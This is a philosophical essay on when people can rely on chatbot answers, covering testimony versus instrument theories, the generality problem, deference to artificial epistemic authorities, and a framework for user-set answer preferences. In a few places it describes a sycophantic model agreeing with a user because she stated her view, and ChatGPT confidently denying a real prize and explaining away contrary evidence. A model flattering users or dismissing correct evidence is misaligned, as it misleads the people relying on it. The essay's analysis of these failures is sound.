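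Iizuka points out that a device can be useful without being accurate. Someone who sets the kitchen clock ten minutes fast can still tell the time from it, because the error is always the same. A clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast would be useless. So a user needs the output to depend on the facts in a stable way, and needs to know how to interpret it.

Users can also learn a chatbot's patterns of error and correct for them. Iizuka found that when ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered "defeat" with a word for losing a contest or a lawsuit, missing its technical meaning. A philosopher who has noticed this pattern can correct the term. Users can test a chatbot for such patterns more freely than they could test a person, since it would be rude to ask a colleague the same question in twenty slightly different ways to find his weak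 spots. Millions of users can also share their results.

Many errors follow no pattern that a user could learn. For these, Iizuka considers a reader who either accepts or ignores each answer. Suppose that a chatbot gives 60 true answers and 40 false ones, and that the reader judges nine in ten of each kind correctly. She accepts 54 true answers and 4 false ones, so about 93 percent of the beliefs she forms are true, even though the chatbot is a mediocre source. The drawback is that she ignores 6 true answers.

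The result depends heavily on the reader's skill, and Iizuka doesn't claim that real readers are this good. A reader who judges only six in ten answers correctly accepts 36 truths and 16 falsehoods, so the share of accepted answers that are true falls to 69 percent. A reader who had never heard of Machado would probably have done no better than that with ChatGPT's fluent denial. It is also unclear whether the cues people use to spot other people's false statements work on a machine's output at all.

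### Neither witness nor thermometer

Freiman thinks chatbots fit neither category. Theories of instruments deal with signs such as the position of a needle, whereas a chatbot produces sentences. Theories of testimony assume a human speaker who has intentions, is accountable to others, and can betray their trust. In 2023 he proposed a third category, technology-based beliefs, for beliefs people form from a non-human source's statements in ordinary language. Iizuka objects that this was only a rough sketch that didn't explain when such beliefs are justified.

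The following year Freiman introduced the term "AI-testimony". On his definition, a person gains knowledge of a claim from a conversational AI in this way if:

1. the output states the claim, or the person can infer the claim from it;
2. an AI generates the output, and an algorithm delivers it with no other human directly involved;
3. the person experiences the output much as she would experience another human telling her the same thing;
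4. the claim is true.

The second condition excludes a recorded station announcement and a phone that reads out a text message from Freiman's brother. It includes a virtual assistant that looks up vaccination figures in World Health Organization data and composes a reply.

These four conditions are too weak to guarantee knowledge. Suppose a model picks one of two candidates at random and happens to name the real winner of a prize. All four conditions can hold, so the user would count as knowing who won even though the model guessed. The third condition doesn't help, since how human an answer feels has no obvious bearing on whether the reader knows it is true. The definition makes more sense as a way to identify a type of source, but it still needs a reliability requirement, which Wheeler and Sosa both include.

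In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects to coining terms like "AI-testimony" at all. He thinks it doesn't help anyone decide which AI to rely on, and that a new definition can exclude the wrong cases. For example, a student generates several essays with language models, picks one and hands it in. Her professor realizes this but still learns something about the Soviet media from the essay. This looks like a good example of learning from an AI, but it may not count as AI-testimony because a human chose the output.

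Bell proposes that philosophers treat AIs *as if* they were testifiers, without claiming that they are. A physicist can learn about one system by studying another that resembles it in the right respects, and Bell takes his account of those respects from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The two systems must share observable features, and in the familiar system those features must be responsible for the property being studied. There must also be no known difference that would stop the features from having the same effect in the unfamiliar system.

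When people have to choose between human experts on a subject they know nothing about, they look at the experts' track records, whether other experts agree, and signs of bias. These help show who is likely to be right, whether or not the source has beliefs, so Bell thinks the advice to check them also applies to choosing between two AIs. Advice about judging an expert's sincerity wouldn't apply, because an AI has no sincerity to judge.

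This approach is sensible, and it explains why people can talk loosely about "AI testimony" without being confused. But Bell concedes that it works better for questions about the role an AI plays, such as when to defer to a system whose workings nobody can follow, than for questions that depend on how an AI is built. His example of the second kind is what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief, which is close to what Earp needed to know.

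The analogy is also weaker for track records, which Bell treats as identical in people and AIs. They are identical as counts of right and wrong answers, but people use a record to predict the next answer, relying on what they know about how people learn. A pharmacist who reliably handles difficult drug interactions probably also knows the common doses. Nobody has an equally well-tested rule of thumb for predicting what a chatbot will get right from what it has got right before.

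### Which track record?

ChatGPT's reliability varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the version of the model, whereas a household thermometer has roughly the same error rate wherever it hangs. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, compares learning from a chatbot with learning from a calculator, whose users pretend that it answers their questions. But he doubts that there can be a general theory of what we can learn from chatbots, because they differ from one another much more than people do.

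Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in 1998. Reliabilism judges a belief by how often the process behind it produces true beliefs, but any process can be described in many ways, each with its own success rate. Earp's exchange can be described as ChatGPT answering a question, answering a question about a prize, or answering a question about the previous October.

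Some invented figures show how much the choice can matter. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions. It correctly answers 873 of the 900 questions about settled facts (97 percent) and 20 of the 100 about the past few months (20 percent), so its overall score is about 89 percent. A user who relies on the overall score will trust the model slightly too little on settled facts and far too much on recent events.

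Narrower descriptions are better up to a point. At the extreme, a description that included Earp's exact words, the date and the reply he received would have a success rate of zero. That rate is accurate, but nobody could have known it without already knowing who won the prize. Narrower descriptions also leave less evidence for estimating the success rate. If a model gets 36 out of 40 questions right in a small field, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77 to 96 percent.

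*Grounding Without Corrective Control*, from August 2026, offers a way to choose the description. On its account, the description should cover the model together with the records, tools and reviewers used for the task, and include how a mistake about this particular subject could be discovered and change the answer. The sentence "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is well supported if it comes from a calibrated laboratory test, whose errors would show up in later checks. It is poorly supported if a model produces it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. The wording is the same in both cases, so even if people learn from words, as Lackey holds, they still have to consider how the words were produced.

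The same paper, which holds that models inherit the products of testimony but not its standing, also explains how a source that knows nothing could be reliable. The inheritance is valuable only if the people who wrote the text had been correcting it against the facts and the effects of their corrections survive training. A model trained on dense propaganda would also inherit very regular patterns, but the writers would have corrected that text to fit the party line. The inheritance also cannot include corrections made after training ends, so ChatGPT's denial about Machado fits this account well.

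The account predicts that a model working from its training alone will do well on subjects with plenty of stable text, and badly on recent events, obscure sources and anything that requires a fresh measurement. Search should help mainly with what is on record. For example, a system that searches medical guidelines may be reliable about the recommended treatment but unreliable about whether a particular patient needs it today. The paper describes a test in which a model gets a search tool and a measuring tool in turn, to see whether search helps mainly with questions about what is on record and measurement mainly with questions that need new data. It gives no measured error rates from real systems. It also requires researchers to fix their description of the system before they look at the results, since otherwise they could explain away any failure by changing the description.

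None of this solves the generality problem in principle, but users only need classes of question that they can recognise before reading the answer and within which the success rate doesn't vary much. For example, questions about events since the model's training ended form a good class if users know that date, but questions that are hard for the model don't, because users can't tell which ones those are.

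### Publishing reliability by subject

If people use models as instruments, the most useful thing a developer can give them is a record of how reliable the model is on each kind of question. A single overall score is a poor substitute, as the 89 percent figure shows. The record should state which version the developer tested, whether it had access to search, and how many questions each figure rests on. The test questions should resemble what users actually type, including vague and badly worded questions, because a model that scores well on neat examination questions may do worse on these. Developers should repeat the tests for each new version. The record should also list regular faults, like the mistranslated terms, so that users can correct for them.

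Few users could test a model on hundreds of questions about drug doses, so they would have to rely on someone else's test results, as Sosa's second condition allows. A developer has an interest in good results, so users would have more reason to believe an outside tester.

A table on a company's website would also not have helped Earp much, since he was reading the news and wanted a quick answer. Users need to see the error rate with the answer it applies to. A service could sort questions by type and add a warning when the model does badly on that type, such as questions about recent prizes. The sorting would sometimes be wrong too, so the record should include its error rate along with the others.

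## Whether to defer to a more reliable model or weigh its answer with one's own evidence

Suppose a service showed its model's error rates, and a user learned that the model correctly answers nine in ten questions of a certain kind while she correctly answers seven in ten. If the model's answer to one of these questions contradicts her view, she could simply adopt the model's answer, or she could treat it as strong evidence and weigh it against the evidence she already had. Philosophers debated this choice for human experts well before chatbots existed, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies their arguments to AI systems.

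### Letting an authority's judgement replace one's own

An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than you to get the truth in some domain. Jäger (2022) points out in *Epistemic Authority* that we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80 percent of the time an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. Authority also depends on who is asking, so a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish.

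The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons on the matter instead of adding to them. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) treats this replacement, called preemption, as part of what it means to take someone as an authority. For example, a patient thinks his rash is an allergy because he recently changed his soap, and his dermatologist tells him it is a fungus. On Zagzebski's view, he should believe it is a fungus because the dermatologist believes it. He can remember changing his soap, but that should no longer count as a reason for what he believes about the rash. He is justified in deferring if he conscientiously judges that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing her than by working it out himself.

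Her main argument, which she takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. Raz imagined someone who is deciding whether to sell some shares and knows only that his adviser makes the right decision more often than he does. If he always follows her advice, he will make mistakes as rarely as she does, but he will make more if he sometimes overrules her.

Numbers make this easier to see. Take the user and the model from above, and suppose that they answer 100 yes-or-no questions, that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and that their mistakes are independent. On average, the results are:

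| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| User wrong | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The user and the model disagree on 34 questions, and the model is right on 27 of those. The user gets 90 questions right if she always adopts the model's answer, but 80 if she keeps her own answer on a random half of the disagreements.

Arnon Keren accepts preemption but thinks this argument for it fails. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren observes that a shareholder can only sell or not sell, but a believer can also suspend judgement. If the user suspends judgement whenever she and the model disagree, she ends up with 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones, instead of 90 and 10. She gives up 27 true beliefs to avoid 7 false ones, which may be worthwhile when errors do serious harm.

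Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that the user will do best to withhold belief when the authority does. She allows that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth may reasonably withhold more often. I don't think her reply fully meets the objection, because the authority usually decides whether to commit without knowing what the user thinks. In the table, the model is wrong on 7 of the 34 disagreements but only 3 of the 66 agreements, so disagreement is a useful warning sign that only the user has.

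Keren also argues that a source can be more reliable than the person asking and still not be reliable enough to justify belief. In one example, Al knows nothing about a subject, and Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to get it wrong. Copying Sue's opinion is Al's best option, but it doesn't justify his belief if she is probably wrong too. Similarly, a chatbot asked about an obscure topic may do much better than a user who would be guessing and still be wrong most of the time.

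### Can a machine be an authority?

Zagzebski says in passing that a satellite navigation system can be authoritative for a driver, though she thinks that authority between people is stronger because it involves trust. Rico Hauswald has since argued that language models can be epistemic authorities. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) describes the problem Hauswald was trying to solve. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about its subject than a novice does. If models have no beliefs, they know and understand nothing, so they can't be authorities. But users relate to them much as novices relate to experts. To resolve this, one could deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority.

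Hauswald redefines deference so that someone defers to a model when she takes its output as a strong enough sign of the truth to believe what it suggests. This is appropriate when the outputs are reliably related to the truth, which is close to what reliabilists require of any source.

Mizrahi objects that models produce bullshit and that nobody can hold them to account. Other philosophers raise both objections to calling a model's answers testimony. These may be good reasons not to respect a model as one respects a scholar, but they don't show that a user would get more answers right by ignoring it.

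Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions are. They think expertise requires both intellectual abilities and a relation to understanding, and that AI systems have neither. They therefore deny that people are obliged to rely on a system just because it is highly accurate. They think a person and a system can together be an expert, once the person has successfully made the system part of her own work. A radiologist who knows which scans her software tends to misread might be an example. IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics, reports the concession that AI can hold a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

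There is less disagreement here than there first seems to be. Majszak and Sartori (2026) say in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that people who compare AI with human experts needn't be claiming that AI is an expert, only that it could be a source of epistemic authority. The grandmother shows that someone can be an epistemic authority without being an expert. What matters for the user in the example is that the model is right 20 percentage points more often than she is. Its lack of understanding matters to her if it makes the model fail on unusual questions where an expert would have seen a difficulty, and in that case the model should score lower on those questions in a good test.

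### Lange's case against full deference

Lange calls AI systems that play this role artificial epistemic authorities, and he thinks some plausibly exist. He defines AI preemptionism as the view that a user should treat the output of a recognised artificial authority, within its domain, as a reason that replaces her own reasons for or against a claim. He sees the view's appeal, since in some narrow domains such systems are very accurate and don't get tired. But he thinks three familiar objections to preemption apply more strongly to AI than to people.

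One problem is uncritical deference. A layperson may have a good reason that the authority lacks. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who was once a trainee pilot. Bocheński had carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and climbed into his own plane without explaining why. Bocheński eventually followed him, but he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Lange thinks that an AI system's good record and hidden reasoning will lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know.

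Another problem is entrenchment, which Jennifer Lackey raised about human communities. Someone brought up by white supremacists will probably choose white supremacists as her authorities, and under preemption she should then set aside the doubts that might have led her to reject their views. Jäger answers that white supremacists aren't in a better position to know anything, so by his definition they aren't authorities. That is true, but it doesn't help her if she can't tell. Lange worries that AI systems can also shape what their users see, and that they don't show hesitation or self-doubt when they go wrong. The second worry is overstated for chatbots, which can hedge and sometimes contradict themselves, but ChatGPT showed Earp no hesitation.

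Lange's remaining objection is that preemption leaves people without their own reasons for their beliefs. A doctor who drops her reading of a scan in favour of a program's unexplained verdict has only that verdict to support her diagnosis. If she deferred to a human colleague instead, she could usually reconstruct some of the reasoning. Lange adds that specialists who always defer may lose the skill needed to catch mistakes.

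The objection about uncritical deference is the most damaging of these because it challenges preemption by the same standard used to defend it. According to the track-record argument, the user will have more true beliefs if she defers, but she may have fewer if she disregards good evidence that the system never had.

Lange therefore prefers the total evidence view, on which an authority's judgement is one reason to weigh with all the others. He turns it into a rule. A user should defer to a recognised artificial authority unless at least one of these conditions holds:

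1. **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. **New evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

If one does hold, she should not defer, or should reconsider deferring. At least two of them held for Earp. He was asking about an event from the previous October, and the *New York Times* disagreed with ChatGPT. He also remembered the headlines, which was evidence the model probably didn't have.

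Lange suggests that a user with new evidence can give it to the system and ask for an updated assessment. This is sensible advice, but the model may not give the evidence the right weight. ChatGPT, for example, explained away the evidence that Earp gave it.

Lange's rule is also closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of its four conditions holds, the user defers and her own reasons play no further part, whereas if she weighed everything, her reasons would move her confidence a little in every case. Some defenders of preemption have proposed weaker versions of it, and Hauswald, who accepts artificial authorities, rejects these too. In *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism*, he argues that some of them can't explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule can explain this, because it allows her to disagree as long as one of the conditions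 holds.

### How much the two views differ in practice

Suppose the user and the model from the table consider a yes-or-no question, and the odds are even before either of them answers. The model is right nine times in ten, so its answer counts 9 to 1 in favour of that answer. The user's own judgement counts 7 to 3. If their mistakes are independent, she can weigh the two together by multiplying the odds.

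- If they agree, the odds are 9 × 7 to 1 × 3, which is 63 to 3. The shared answer is right about 95 percent of the time.
- If they disagree, the odds are 9 × 3 to 1 × 7 in the model's favour, which is 27 to 7. The model is right about 79 percent of the time.

Someone who defers to the model is 90 percent confident in its answer whether or not their own evidence agrees. Someone who weighs the answer with their own evidence is 95 percent confident when the two agree and 79 percent confident when they disagree. Both accept the model's answer every time, so they would get the same score in a quiz. The difference in confidence matters when the user decides whether to look further. At 79 percent, the answer is wrong about one time in five, which is often enough to make a quick search worthwhile.

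The two views differ on which answer the user should believe only when her evidence against the model is stronger than 9 to 1. Her ordinary judgement is much weaker evidence than that. But suppose she finds a different answer in a newspaper that gets such things right 19 times in 20. The odds are now 19 to 9 in the newspaper's favour, so she should believe the newspaper with about 68 percent confidence, whereas under preemption she would keep the model's answer. In Earp's case the odds probably favoured the newspaper even more, because a model that has no information about recent events shouldn't be given odds of 9 to 1 on them.

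Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, instead takes a weighted average of the two opinions. In his example, Maria is an expert whose opinion should count twice as much as his own, so if she is 80 percent confident of something and he is 90 percent confident, he ends up at about 83 percent. Averaging is reasonable here because both people are judging the same evidence, but it gives the wrong result when the evidence is separate. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident of an answer and a user independently reaches the same answer with 70 percent confidence. The same weights would put her at 83 percent, below the model's 90, even though her evidence adds support for its answer. Katherine Dormandy makes the general point, in an argument that Jäger reports, that an authority's belief together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone.

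A lot therefore depends on whether the user's evidence is independent of the model's. Suppose instead that the model takes account of everything she knows, so it correctly answers all 70 of the questions she gets right, plus 20 more. The two success rates are the same as before, but now they disagree on only 20 questions, and the model is right on all of them. They agree on the other 80, but both are wrong on 10 of those, so a shared answer is right only 87.5 percent of the time. In this case, a disagreement should make her *more* confident in the model.

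Preemptionists have roughly this situation in mind. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that when an authority believes something, a layperson typically has reason to think the authority has assessed her evidence better than she has. If so, she should stop relying on that evidence directly. Whether this is true depends on the question. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with asking a doctor about one's own illness. The layperson has nothing relevant to tell Higgs that he doesn't already know, but the patient has symptoms that the doctor can't observe. A chatbot's user may be in either position, sometimes within a single conversation, and the chatbot's answer won't reflect anything she leaves out of her question.

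### When users misjudge their own evidence

A preemptionist can reply that this arithmetic assumes the user knows how good her evidence is. Real users may think their evidence favors their answer by 19 to 1 when it favors it by only 7 to 3. Suppose the user in the table feels certain in 10 of the 34 disagreements and overrules the model in those 10. If her certainty is unrelated to who is right, she will be right in about 2 of them and wrong in about 8, and her total of correct answers will fall from 90 to 84. Overruling the model helps her only if she is right more than half the times she does it.

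This is a good reply, but it depends on how well people can tell when they know better, which is an empirical question. They can also err in the other direction, by accepting a model's wrong answers despite having good evidence against them. For a user who can't tell strong evidence from weak, always deferring could well be the better policy.

Dougherty would say that a person who doubts her own reasoning should give it very little weight, but not zero. He thinks it makes sense to set it aside completely in only two situations. One is when she is certain that she has no idea what she is doing, though he thinks nobody should ever be certain of that. The other is when she hasn't started thinking about the question and learns that someone else is so much better placed to answer it that starting would be a waste of time. This second situation is very common with chatbots. Earp, for example, had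 no theory of his own about why Machado had won. But it only justifies not collecting evidence, and people who already have evidence still have no reason to discard it.

Giving one's own evidence a very small weight will rarely change which answer a person accepts, so the practical disagreement is about which exceptions a user should allow herself. Thomas Grundmann, a preemptionist, argues in *Preemptive Authority* (2021) that laypeople shouldn't use their own reasons about the subject against an expert's testimony. That seems hard to accept if a trusted doctor one day recommends taking 4,000 pills a day. His solution, as Jäger describes it, is that a layperson can still use reasons that don't require knowledge of the field. Other authorities may disagree, the expert may have made a logical mistake, or the claim may have consequences that are false in some other subject.

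A chatbot's user can make all of these checks. I would also have her consider whether she has evidence she can point to, such as a document, a measurement or a symptom she hadn't mentioned. A feeling that the answer is wrong is a reason to check it, but usually not a reason to reject it. The table includes 7 questions on which the user is right and the model wrong, and under this policy she will keep her correct answer only where she has specific evidence for it. But the policy limits the damage that overconfidence can do. The total evidence view seems right about how confident she should be, while preemption is a decent rule for someone who has no specific evidence against a well-tested source's answer.

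### What a model must disclose

A user can apply Lange's conditions only if she can tell whether they hold. Lange asks that a system show sustained accuracy in its domain, that people can keep checking its reliability, and that users can notice when they should stop deferring. He admits that few current systems would qualify and that commercial pressure makes the conditions hard to meet. Narrow medical imaging tools come closest, because they go through clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results. A general chatbot is much further from meeting them, since it will answer questions that nobody has tested it on.

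A published record of the model's reliability by subject, including its regular faults, would let a user check for domain mismatch and signs of unreliability. Conflicts between authorities are harder, because anyone who asks enough chatbots will eventually find one that disagrees. A conflict counts only if the disagreeing source is comparably reliable, so she needs success rates that she can compare. She also needs to know where each answer came from, because two models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. When good sources disagree on a question, the model should mention the disagreement even if its answer favours one side.

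The condition about new evidence requires the model to disclose what its answer is based on. If a nurse asks about a dose and the model assumes the patient has healthy kidneys, the model should state that assumption so that she can see that the blood test in front of her is new information. A service can reliably list the documents its search retrieved. A model's own description of what it took into account is less reliable, because it is another output and may be wrong.

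To weigh an answer, she also needs some idea of how likely it is to be right, and the model must reach it without being influenced by her opinion. If she writes that she is fairly sure the answer is yes, a sycophantic model may agree because she said so. She would then count her own opinion twice, and the 95 percent from the worked example would no longer apply. She can avoid this by asking before she gives her own view.

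## The view that users should set the terms on which they are told things

Some users want less information than Lange's rule requires a model to disclose. A nurse checking a dose may want the model's assumptions, its source and a confidence estimate, while someone settling an argument in a pub would probably find these details a nuisance. Clark and colleagues, four researchers at the University of Washington, think users should be able to set what a model tells them themselves. Their Epistemic Alignment Framework, from April 2025, describes what a user might want to set and lists ten challenges in communicating those preferences to a system.

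The view is appealing because each user usually knows what she wants an answer for and how bad a mistake would be for her, whereas a developer who sets one default balance between telling users something false and leaving them uninformed sets it for everyone. But a user's choice only helps if she understands what she is choosing and the system carries it out, and both are hard to ensure.

### Good inquiry, and different ideas of it

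The framework takes its picture of good inquiry from the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder. In *Online illusions of understanding* (2020), he points out that inquiry involves tasks that guide the search but don't themselves produce answers. A person has to ask a good question, choose a way of answering it, judge the evidence and decide when to stop. De Ridder worries that people online hand these tasks over to technology that wasn't designed for them. Someone who types "Why are professors" into Google may see "lazy", "overpaid" and "weird" among the suggestions, because autocomplete reflects common searches, and she may end up asking a worse question than the one she had in mind. In the search results, popularity serves as a substitute for quality, and there is always another link to click. She may feel she has done her research when she has mostly read what was popular, which de Ridder calls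 an illusion of understanding.

A chatbot can take over all of these tasks in a single reply, and the user sees only the result. Clark and colleagues go through de Ridder's tasks one at a time to find where a user might want a say. Their version of the list has five tasks, including recognising when one already has an answer. They say the list lets them cover a whole inquiry, but they don't connect any of their ten challenges to that task. This gap matters because a fluent reply looks finished even when it isn't.

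Their other starting point is research in educational psychology on epistemic cognition, or how people think about knowledge. Chinn and Rinehart describe a person's outlook by her aims, her ideals and the processes she considers reliable. Suppose a historian and an engineer both ask why a bridge collapsed. The historian may want to know who ignored which warning and expect documents, while the engineer may want to know which part failed under what load and expect calculations. Researchers have found that such outlooks vary between cultures and academic disciplines, so one style of answer is unlikely to satisfy everyone.

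The fact that people have different outlooks on knowledge doesn't show that a model should accommodate all of them. Some people, for example, think a claim is proven once their favourite broadcaster repeats it. Clark and colleagues themselves say that the aim isn't to tailor outputs to preferences at the expense of everything else, and they name sycophancy and harmful content as dangers.

### The profile and the distance

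Clark and colleagues describe how a user wants knowledge delivered with an epistemic profile, which has three parts:

- **Error tolerance**, a number *r* from 0 to 1. At 0 the user wants as little false information as possible, and at 1 she wants as much coverage as possible.
- **Presentation**, a partial order *p* on the possible responses. This is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked, for example if she prefers short answers to long ones but doesn't care about bullet points.
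- **Aids**, a list *t* of yes-or-no choices about features that would help her judge whether to rely on an answer, such as citations.

The system has a profile of the same form, which describes how it actually delivers knowledge. User and system are misaligned when the distance between their profiles exceeds an acceptable threshold (*d*(*E*ᵤ, *E*ₛ) > *θ*).

Two profiles could lead to different answers to Earp's question of why María Corina Machado won the Nobel Peace Prize. A newspaper reporter might ask it while checking a sentence before publication, and a student while preparing for a seminar on Venezuelan politics.

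| | Reporter | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Presentation | A short answer over a long one | Background over a bare fact |
| Aid: somewhere to check the answer | Yes | No |
| Aid: date when the model's information ends | Yes | Yes |
| Aid: confidence in each claim | No | Yes |

Suppose the model's information ends before the Nobel award and it can't search. It is 97 percent sure that Machado shared the Sakharov Prize in 2024 and 60 percent sure that she hasn't won the Nobel. The framework has no rule for turning error tolerance into behaviour, but a simple one would be to include a claim only if the model is more than 1 − *r* sure of it. The model would then need to be more than 90 percent sure for the reporter and more than 50 percent sure for the student.

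The reporter gets two or three sentences saying that Machado shared the Sakharov Prize in 2024, that the model's information ends on a certain date and doesn't settle whether she has won the Nobel, and that the Nobel committee's website will have the answer. The student gets a longer reply with some background on the Venezuelan opposition and the date the model's information ends. It also says that Machado probably hasn't won the Nobel, and marks this as 60 percent sure. That claim is false, but it was labeled as only slightly more likely than not, and the student had accepted that risk in return for fuller answers.

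Neither profile leads to the reply Earp got, and it's hard to imagine anyone choosing settings that would. The reply would have served nearly every user badly, so the fault wasn't a mismatch between what one user wanted and how the system usually responds. The framework is better suited to cases in which two reasonable people want different things.

The formula also needs a good deal more work before anyone could measure misalignment with it, because Clark and colleagues never specify the distance or the threshold. Leaving presentation aside, suppose a user has an error tolerance of 0.1 and wants four aids. System A has an error tolerance of 0.2 but offers only one of the aids. System B has an error tolerance of 0.8 and offers all four. If the distance is the gap in error tolerance plus the share of missing aids, A is at 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85 and B is at 0.7, so B is the better match. If the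 gap in error tolerance counts double, A is at 0.95 and B is at 1.4, so A is better. A nurse should surely prefer A, since B would give her many more wrong doses, even if it cited a source for each. But that is a judgement about what matters to nurses, which the definition does not settle.

Presentation is harder still, because nobody could write out a ranking of every possible reply. The definition also lacks the limit that Clark and colleagues put on personalization. If a user ranks flattering replies above accurate ones and the system does the same, the two profiles match on presentation. To rule this out, the definition would need a condition that no preference could override.

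A profile is also set for a person, but how much harm an error does depends on the question. A nurse who wants no guesses about drug doses may welcome them at a pub quiz. Clark and colleagues say that people sometimes want deep understanding and sometimes only a passing familiarity. So it would make more sense to attach a profile to a kind of task, with the person's general preferences as a fallback.

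### The ten challenges

The requests in this table paraphrase instructions that Clark and colleagues collected from users, or adapt examples from their discussion.

| Challenge | What it concerns | What a user might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the need for prompting expertise | Good answers shouldn't depend on clever wording | "Always reason carefully before you reply, without my having to ask." |
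| Well-calibrated abstention | Declining at the right times, neither too often nor too rarely | "If you can't answer with high confidence, tell me so." |
| Range of viewpoints | Which positions to include | "On contentious subjects, give me several points of view." |
| Hedging language | Neutrality or caution that hides how strong each position is | "Skip the qualifiers and tell me which view has more support." |
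| Frame-dependence | Answers that change with culture or setting | "I'm in India, so tell me what counts as polite here." |
| Ambiguity resolution | Questions with more than one reasonable reading | "If my question is unclear, ask what I mean first." |
| User attributes | What the user already knows and needs | "I work in computer security, so leave out the basics." |
| Minimizing sycophancy | Agreement that the user's claims haven't earned | "Look for faults in what I say and challenge them." |
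| Effective routing | Using the right tool for the job | "Run code for anything that has to be accurate." |
| Citation and reference verification | Sources that exist and support the claim | "Link every law you mention to an official text." |

The range of viewpoints a model includes is easy to confuse with how much it hedges, but a user can consistently ask for more viewpoints and less hedging. Wikipedia includes major viewpoints and significant minority ones with prominent advocates, a rule that Clark and colleagues consider clear but perhaps too restrictive. Once a model has chosen which positions to include, it still has to convey how much support each has. If it gives equal space to both sides of a question on which nearly all specialists agree, it misrepresents the state of opinion even though it includes both positions.

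The difference between frame-dependence and ambiguity is subtler. Eating with the left hand is acceptable in most places but impolite in India, so an answer that assumes the wrong country is wrong for the person asking. "How do I make a secure password?" has several correct answers, and the best one depends on whether the person asking is elderly, a typical consumer or a security professional.

Clark and colleagues would give the user less control over routing. They argue that companies can safely decide which tool to use, such as whether to look something up in documentation or answer from memory, with little loss to the user's freedom. This is in tension with de Ridder's warning, since choosing a strategy is one of the tasks he doesn't want people to hand over entirely. Their proposal seems reasonable as long as the service shows which tool it used, so that a user who disagrees can overrule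 the choice.

The ten challenges are a useful checklist, though they don't follow as neatly from the profile as the framework suggests. A caption divides them three, four and three among the profile's three parts, while the discussion divides them four, four and two.

### What Reddit users asked for

To see whether users care about these challenges, Clark and colleagues studied custom instructions, standing requests that a chatbot applies to every new conversation. They searched Reddit forums about ChatGPT, Claude and the companies behind them for posts from the previous two years, and collected direct replies of more than 100 characters. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to pick out the replies that contained instructions, which left 128. They then used a larger model, GPT-4o, to label each instruction with the challenges it addressed.

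According to these labels, 92.1 percent of the instructions addressed at least one challenge and 80.3 percent addressed several. (These percentages match 117 and 102 instructions out of 127, so one of the 128 seems to have been left out.) Two human experts checked the labels independently and reached a kappa of 0.8875, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the experts would have agreed half the time by chance, this kappa means they agreed about 94 percent of the time.

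All ten challenges turned up, but this is weaker support for the framework than the "strong empirical validation" Clark and colleagues call it. The prompt for GPT-4o listed the ten challenges and told it to look for text matching each one, so it could not report an eleventh. Some of the definitions are also so broad that almost any custom instruction would fit them. One covers any text that helps the model understand the user's context or needs, which is much of what people use custom instructions for. The high kappa shows that the experts judged the labels similarly, but they might have done so with a quite different list of ten. A better test would be to have people sort the raw instructions into their own groups and see whether anything like the ten emerged.

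Some of the published examples fit their labels badly. The hedging challenge is supposed to be about avoiding excessive neutrality. One of its two examples tells ChatGPT to avoid "Morality Advice and Qualifiers", but the other says that it "must remain neutral". The label evidently covers any instruction about neutrality, whether the user wants more of it or less. A developer who saw only the totals might remove hedges for everyone, including the people who had asked for them. The examples do support the case for user control, since two people wanted opposite things from the same product.

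The sample is also unusual, because these people had written instructions and cared enough to post them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that only about 8 percent of the user discussions it analysed were about custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Some users ignored the flattering parts of a reply, and many moved to another chatbot. The Reddit study shows that some people want these controls badly enough to improvise them, but it can't show how many.

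Clark and colleagues found that users improvise instructions based on three popular folk theories of how models work. The most common is that a model has bad default habits that the user must explicitly forbid. Users banned apologies, emojis and disclaimers about expertise, and one wrote in capitals that the model must never mention American units. Banning disclaimers is risky because the user may lose a useful warning along with the boilerplate.

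Other users tell the model to act as the most qualified expert on the subject. This instruction deals with several challenges at once, since it suggests a setting and a point of view, but it tends to limit the answer to one person's perspective. It may also make the answer sound more authoritative without making it more accurate.

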